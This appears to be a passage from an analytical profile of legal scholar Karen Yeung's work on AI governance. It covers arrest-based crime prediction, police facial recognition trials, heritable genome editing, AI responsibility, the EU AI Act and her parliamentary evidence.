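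Such a danger can arise when developers train a tool to predict crime using arrests, because they have no record of everyone who commits an offence. In a hypothetical case, two districts each have 1,000 residents, of whom 100 commit an offence in a given year. The police patrol the first district more heavily and arrest 40 of its offenders, against 20 in the second. A tool trained on these arrests will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, although they offend at the same rate. An officer who sees only the score cannot tell that it partly reflects where the police patrolled.

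Using arrests as a measure therefore affects whether the authority treats people equally and can give good reasons for its decisions. Yeung and Harkens's legal analysis of a few tools can show that a design conflicts with a legal principle, but not how often the conflict leads to a worse decision or whether officials would do better without the tool.

### Facial recognition trials by European police

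Live facial recognition is software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. Yeung and Li (2025), in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, compared trials of the technology by police in four places:

| Place | Trials | People on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| London | Ten operational trials, 2016–2019 | People of interest to the police |
| South Wales | 69 operational trials, 2017–2020 | People of interest to the police |
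| Berlin | A trial at a railway station, 2017–2018 | Volunteers (312 in the first phase, 201 in the second) |
| Nice | Three days at a carnival entrance, 2019 | Eight volunteers |

They chose well-publicised trials and relied on public documents in English. They then asked whether each trial could produce reliable knowledge and whether the police had conducted it ethically and lawfully.

The trials with volunteers could test how accurately the software recognised faces. In Berlin the volunteers carried transmitters, so the organisers knew when one had walked past and could count the faces that the software missed. The British police had no way of counting the wanted people who passed the cameras unnoticed, so their trials could not establish the software's accuracy. To check for racial bias, the London police also had to guess the ethnicity of the people the software picked out. In Nice the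 organisers knew who the volunteers were, and the city declared the trial a success. But the trial tested eight people at a controlled entrance, which shows little about how well the software would work in a crowded street.

The British trials could have answered the more practical question of whether the technology helps the police catch people. In London, officers approached people 27 times after an alert. They confirmed that the software had identified the right person in 10 cases, and made nine arrests. South Wales Police wanted to know whether the technology prevented crime, but researchers from Cardiff University could not measure any effect.

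Yeung and Li thought it misleading to call the London operations trials, since people the software picked out could be arrested. They also doubted that the watchlists were lawful, because human rights law allows the police to interfere with privacy only when this is necessary and proportionate, and some of the categories on the lists were very broad. Besides people wanted on arrest warrants, the lists included vulnerable people and others whose presence might pose a risk at an event.

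Police in Britain generally need reasonable suspicion before they can detain someone, and a facial recognition alert alone does not provide it. Yet evaluations found a "presumption to intervene" when the software flagged someone, according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*. Some London officers also treated avoiding the cameras as suspicious, although officers in one set of trials had been briefed that this was not suspicious in itself.

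Four cases chosen for their publicity cannot show how police forces generally behave, and trials that ended in 2020 provide little evidence of how accurate current software is. A lack of good evidence for a benefit does not prove that there is none. To measure any benefit, researchers would have to compare similar police operations with and without the cameras. Yeung and Li's findings are more relevant to how police should test new technology. Police should decide beforehand what a trial is meant to find out and what would count as success, and they should protect the rights of people who have not agreed to take part.

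### The police case and the law in Britain

Police argue for live facial recognition on the grounds that wanted people are hard to find in a crowd. By the end of the London trials, the watchlist had grown from about 250 people to more than 2,000, far more than an officer could memorise. The National Physical Laboratory, which evaluated the trials for the Metropolitan Police, concluded that the technology was a valuable tool. Researchers from the University of Essex, who also evaluated the trials, criticised their effect on privacy and the lack of consultation. The force adopted the technology permanently in January 2020.

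Supporters of police AI also deny that forces are acting recklessly. *Beyond Responsible AI*, from the Society of Evidence Based Policing, points to national guidance on responsible use and maintains that policing "is not walking in blindly". It also calls for forces to share evidence on whether their tools help in practice, which is close to what Yeung and Li want. Urquhart and Miranda (2022) interviewed 26 frontline officers about live facial recognition and reported their concerns about inaccuracy and intrusiveness, as well as their views on its usefulness.

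The leading court case arose from the Welsh trials. Edward Bridges, a privacy campaigner, sued South Wales Police with the support of the human rights group Liberty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached human rights, data protection and equality law. It did not rule that all police use of the technology was unlawful, and lawyers and ministers have since disagreed about how much the judgment permits.

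Police forces still rely on their general common-law powers to keep the peace and prevent crime. They often say that existing human rights and data protection law is enough, according to City AM's *AI watchdog slams government over facial recognition rollout*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, disagrees and describes the law on biometric data as fragmented.

Use of the technology has grown. The Home Office announced a large expansion in August 2025, and in April 2026 it promised £115 million for a national centre, Police.AI, to help all 43 forces in England and Wales adopt AI tools. Storer (2026) reported in May that each force still largely decided for itself how to buy, test and use such tools, and that the law was falling behind.

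Some critics want a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. Gikay, in *Regulating use by law enforcement authorities of live facial recognition technology*, prefers gradual changes to existing law, including national rules on watchlists. Such rules could address one of Yeung and Li's main objections, but they would not settle whether the technology catches enough wanted people to justify scanning everyone else who walks past.

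## Advisory roles and public evidence

Since 2016 Yeung has advised public bodies on subjects from embryo editing to police cameras. Her influence on the results depends on her role. A rapporteur drafts a committee's report and may write it almost alone. A chair has to find a text that the whole group will accept, and a witness has no say in the committee's conclusions.

| Body | Yeung's role | Result |
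|---|---|---|
| Nuffield Council on Bioethics working party | Chair, 2016–2018 | Group report, July 2018 |
| Council of Europe expert committee MSI-AUT | Member and rapporteur from March 2018 | Study in her name, September 2019 |
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | Member from June 2018 | Group guidelines, April 2019 |
| House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee | Witness, October 2021 and December 2023 | Committee report, March 2022, and letter, January 2024 |
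| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Special Adviser to its AI inquiry | Committee report, September 2026 |

Her smaller posts include a seat on the World Economic Forum's council on biotechnology from 2016 to 2018 and an ethics role in the Topol Review of technology in the National Health Service, according to AIMed's *Prof. Karen Yeung*. She also belonged to a Royal Society and British Academy working group on data governance, and the World Economic Forum names her as a joint author of the group's 2017 report. In September 2019 she began advising a Council of Europe group on AI and criminal law, according to the ADM+S Centre.

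### Genome editing and human reproduction

Yeung chaired a working party on heritable genome editing for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that studies ethical questions in biology and medicine. Such editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the person born afterwards can pass the change on to their own children. The working party's eight members worked for two years, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a charity concerned with fertility and genetics. They came from biology, law, ethics and other fields, and they gathered evidence through an open call, an online questionnaire and interviews, according to the Nuffield Council's short guide. Yeung presented the group's joint conclusions in public.

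The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Genome editing and human reproduction* (2018) concluded that heritable editing could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances, subject to two conditions. First, those who use it must aim to secure the welfare of the person who may be born, and the editing must be consistent with that welfare. Second, it must uphold social justice and solidarity, so it must not deepen discrimination or divide society.

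Neither condition limits editing to the prevention of disease. A couple who removed a gene variant that would kill their child in infancy would probably meet both conditions. A couple who paid to make a healthy child taller could argue that the height would benefit the child, but they would probably fail the condition on social justice if only rich parents could buy such advantages.

David King of the campaign group Human Genetics Alert took the conclusion as approval of "designer babies" and called it "an absolute disgrace", as Pocklington reports in *Nuffield report on heritable genome editing* (2018). King wanted an international ban. In *As genome editing moves from the lab into the clinic*, Yeung and Peter Mills, the Council's assistant director, complained that newspaper headlines about designer babies did not do justice to a more nuanced discussion.

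The Nuffield Foundation's *Heritable genome editing* sets out the strict safeguards the Council had recommended. The fertility regulator would license each case separately, clinics would offer editing only within a study that monitored its long-term effects, and a new independent body would encourage public debate. These measures would make editing safer and more open to scrutiny, but they do not answer King's objection to allowing it at all. In the Nuffield Council's press release, Yeung described preventing a specific genetic disorder as an initial use, so she expected that people might later want others.

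### The Council of Europe study on responsibility

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, is responsible for the European Convention on Human Rights. At its first meeting, in March 2018, the Council's committee of 13 experts on automated data processing, AI and human rights (MSI-AUT) decided to study what AI means for the idea of responsibility, with Yeung as rapporteur. The argument of the resulting study, *Responsibility and AI* (2019), is largely Yeung's, although other committee members helped to prepare it. The study includes contributions from two Birmingham colleagues, Ganna Pogrebna and Andrew Howes, but its entry in Britain's 2021 assessment of university research lists no additional authors.

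Yeung distinguishes violations of human rights from tangible harm to health, property or the environment. For example, she treats Facebook's 2016 removal of a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam as a violation of freedom of expression that caused no substantial tangible harm. A self-driving car that injures a wild animal causes tangible harm without violating a human right, while one that kills a pedestrian causes tangible harm and violates a human right.

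The distinction matters because responsibility for a rights violation is generally strict, which means that a victim who has established the violation does not also have to prove fault. For tangible harm, a legal system can choose between several models. Suppose that a delivery robot, which learns from experience, swerves on a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's wrist:

| Model | Who pays, and when |
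|---|---|
| Intention or culpability | The operator, if it meant to cause the injury or knowingly took the risk |
| Risk or negligence | The operator, if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping tests on busy pavements |
| Strict responsibility | The operator, if the robot caused the injury, however careful the operator was |
| Mandatory insurance | An insurer, under a policy that the law obliged the operator to buy |

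A culpability model leaves firms the most freedom to experiment, while strict responsibility gives more weight to other people's safety. Yeung regards the choice between models as a matter of social policy that states should settle openly and democratically, and she does not claim that any one model is right for every case.

She was partly answering the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Makers cannot predict or control a machine that keeps changing after its release, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for what it does. Yeung replies that this assumes people are responsible only for what they freely choose. The law also considers the victim's interest in safety, so it can make a firm pay without finding it blameworthy. In the robot case, Matthias's argument might defeat a claim based on intention, but it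 would not affect one based on strict responsibility.

Yeung admits that other problems are harder. Many firms and individuals may contribute to one system, so it is hard to tell who caused an error. People supervising a machine may take the blame for failures they could barely control, becoming what the study calls "moral crumple zones". Systems from different makers can also interact in ways no one foresaw, as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

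Her general principle is that those who profit from AI must answer for its consequences. To put this into practice, she wants states to prevent violations, with independent regulators that have enough money and power to investigate. She also recommends collective complaints, because a system may harm many people but each too slightly to have good reason to sue.

Strict responsibility for rights violations helps victims less than it first appears, because the claimant still has to establish a violation. The right to privacy, for example, allows interference that is lawful and proportionate. The Convention also binds states, not companies, so a person wronged by a company depends mainly on national law. Yeung accepts this and places the main duty to protect human rights on states.

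The study served as background for a 2019 session at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, according to IGF's *Human Rights & AI Wrongs* (2019). The Council of Europe began work on a legal framework for AI in November 2019. Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* reports that governments had agreed to this work in May, four months before the final study came out. Yeung's draft had existed since November 2018, but it is hard to tell whether it influenced the governments.

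### "Ethics washing" and the EU expert group

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines. The group published them in April 2019 and said that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, meaning reliable in both technical and social terms. Software that screens job applications could be lawful but not robust if, for instance, it rejected good candidates whose CVs had an unusual layout. The group said little about lawfulness because the guidelines covered only ethics and robustness. The guidelines were not legally binding.

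Yeung saw a similar weakness in the ethical codes that technology companies were publishing at the time. Critics called these codes "ethics washing", a way to look responsible without accepting real constraints. In her Council of Europe study, Yeung wrote that this criticism had force because the companies chose their own standards without systematic public involvement, and no outside body could check compliance or punish violations. The codes also set out designers' duties in advance but tended not to say who would compensate people if something went wrong.

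She still welcomed the codes as a sign that the industry took public concern seriously. She proposed backing them with law, independent oversight and outside participation in setting the standards. She developed this proposal with Howes and Pogrebna in a 2020 chapter on AI governance, which the University of Birmingham lists with the subtitle "An End to Ethics Washing".

The same criticism applies to the expert group's guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and group member whom Yeung cites, publicly applied the term to them. In the group's defence, the Commission had asked it for ethics guidelines, not a draft law. The group called lawful AI "equally crucial" in its policy recommendations of June 2019. The Commission proposed binding legislation in April 2021.

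### Legally trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act

The Commission's draft AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as certain kinds of social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour. High-risk uses, including recruitment, had to meet requirements on data, record-keeping and human oversight. Some other systems, such as chatbots, mainly had to disclose that they were AI. The draft placed no new requirements on most remaining uses.

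Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021), in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, assessed the draft. All seven authors had links to Yeung's research group at Birmingham, and she appears last in the list as its head, so the response is joint work. They pointed out that an AI system can comply with the law and still be dangerous if the law is poor. They therefore called AI "legally trustworthy" only if the law that governs it does three things:

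- It assigns responsibility for harms and wrongs and protects fundamental rights.
- It provides effective enforcement and is clear and consistent with other laws, as the rule of law requires.
- It gives the public information about AI and a say in how society governs it, as democracy requires.

Smuha and colleagues strongly supported binding rules and welcomed the bans and a planned public database of high-risk systems. But they thought the draft failed all three tests. Recruitment software illustrates their main objections. Under the draft, its developer would decide whether any remaining risk to applicants was acceptable, check its own compliance and attach a CE mark, the label manufacturers put on toys and electrical goods. A rejected applicant would have no right under the Act to complain or seek redress. The public would have no say in the technical standards the developer followed.

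Smuha and colleagues argued that this misunderstood what a fundamental right is. Anyone who interferes with a right has to show that the interference is necessary and proportionate, whereas a product-safety system lets a firm weigh the risk to other people against the benefits of its product. They also wanted tighter limits on the police use of biometric systems and a ban on emotion recognition software, which is supposed to infer feelings from faces or voices.

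The main argument for a risk-based law is that it puts most of the burden on systems whose mistakes matter most. The maker of a spam filter has little paperwork, while the maker of recruitment software has to test it and document the results. *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article published by Stanford Law School, describes the draft as a sophisticated product-safety framework with requirements that firms must meet before they sell high-risk systems. Britain's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), noted that the draft aimed to make the rules consistent across the EU and give firms legal certainty. Checks before sale also fit Yeung's 2019 call for prevention, since lawsuits usually begin after the damage, but she objected that firms would check themselves.

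Edwards (2022) took a similar view in *Regulating AI in Europe*. She called the draft the world's first comprehensive attempt to regulate AI, but objected that it gave almost no role to the people AI systems affect.

The Act that the EU adopted in June 2024 partly met these objections. It gave people a right to complain to a regulator and, for some high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation. It required many public bodies to assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, and it banned most emotion recognition at work and in schools. In *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), a chapter on the final law, Smuha and Yeung nevertheless found "good reasons for skepticism". In 2021 they and their colleagues had proposed detailed amendments, hoping to repair the draft, but by 2025 the two doubted the Act's design because it still left important tasks to AI developers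 without adequate oversight or redress.

There is little evidence yet on whether Smuha and Yeung are right, because most of the system they criticise has yet to start. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, and the amendment added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on apps that create fake nude images of people.

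### Evidence to Parliament

Yeung first appeared before the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee on 12 October 2021. The other witnesses were Peter Dawson of the Prison Reform Trust and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance. Yeung called the idea that machine learning gives scientific predictions one of the "greatest fallacies of the digital age", according to the committee's transcript, *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021).

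Yeung explained that software that learns from past data tends to repeat its patterns. She described a Carnegie Mellon University experiment with 1,000 simulated web users, half of them men. The male profiles received advertisements for highly paid jobs six times as often as the female ones. A database can also make opinion look like fact. The London Gangs Matrix, a police list of suspected gang members, relied partly on the impressions of officers, schools and community workers, but gave each person a simple coloured risk rating. She wanted the police to relabel tools that learn from arrests as "re-arrest predictors", because an arrest does not prove an offence.

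She also objected to the choice of whom to assess. Authorities hold far more data on poor people than on rich people, so they build tools to predict the behaviour of the poor. She said no one was building similar tools to find the next corporate fraudster, or using data to identify police officers prone to violence against women.

Dawson's evidence was more favourable to software. The Prison Service had recently introduced a digital tool to help decide how secure a prison each inmate needed. He thought the old paper system had been unfair and inconsistent, and that the new one could be better, partly because it left records that people could examine. A biased tool may still be better than the human decisions it replaces. Yeung agreed that computers could help people decide, but said there was too little careful research on when they do.

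Her first recommendation was a law requiring public authorities to disclose the algorithmic tools they use. She also wanted legislation to turn constitutional principles into specific safeguards, and a legal basis for police ethics committees. When a member asked whether Britain needed a counterpart to NICE, the body that evaluates medicines for the health service, she liked the idea but said she had not thought seriously about it.

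The committee's report of March 2022, *Technology rules?*, recommended a compulsory register of algorithms and a national body to set standards and certify new tools. The spread of AI tools without proper oversight had taken members aback, according to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022). Both recommendations are close to what Yeung had discussed, but Carlo had also asked for a register, so Yeung cannot take sole credit for that one. Expert witnesses probably had more influence than usual on this inquiry. The committee's chair, Baroness Hamwee, told the Lords that members had known little about new technologies at the start, according to Parallel Parliament's *Technology rules?* (2022).

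Yeung returned on 12 December 2023 to discuss live facial recognition with two police forces and NEC, which supplied their software. In the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Live facial recognition* (2023), she accepted that the software was becoming more accurate but argued that the police still had to show that it worked in practice and that they had a lawful reason to look for each person on a watchlist. She said the Metropolitan Police had scanned 144,000 faces in 2022 and made eight arrests, none for serious crimes. One watchlist at Oxford Circus held about 9,700 images.

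The police had more recent figures. Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police said that a deployment in Croydon the previous week had led to seven arrests, including that of someone wanted on suspicion of rape. Mark Travis of South Wales Police said that his force had scanned 819,943 people in the past year without a single false alert. This is good evidence that the software rarely flagged the wrong person, but it does not show whether the scanning was worthwhile. Travis also said that his force had made five arrests in 2023, or roughly one for every 160,000 scans. He argued that the cameras deter criminals from coming to large events, but this benefit would not show up in arrest figures and is very difficult to measure.

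Under questioning, Travis and Chiswick also explained that the police select people for watchlists by category, such as those wanted for certain crimes, and do not consider each person individually. Yeung said this "troubles me deeply", because a liberal state should justify its use of coercive power against each individual. She contrasted Britain with the EU, where the AI Act would allow police to use the technology only for specific serious crimes and with a judge's approval. She has been more critical of the Act in her academic work.

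Hamwee wrote to the Home Secretary about live facial recognition on 26 January 2024. The committee had found no clear legal foundation for the technology, no rigorous standards and no consistent training, according to Defsec, a New Zealand security publication. The committee also wanted the public to know that police might one day use the technology across wide areas, Biometric Update reports in *Live facial recognition law and regulatory framework needed*. Yeung had told members that linking cameras across wide areas was already technically possible. The committee agreed with her that Parliament should legislate, but did not call for a ban, which she had been willing to consider in 2021.

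Most recently, Yeung was Special Adviser to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, for its inquiry *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. It also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that buy their systems, and wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm. Yeung had argued in 2019 that those who develop and profit from AI should be responsible for it. But the committee held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions, and it does not say which of its conclusions came from her advice.
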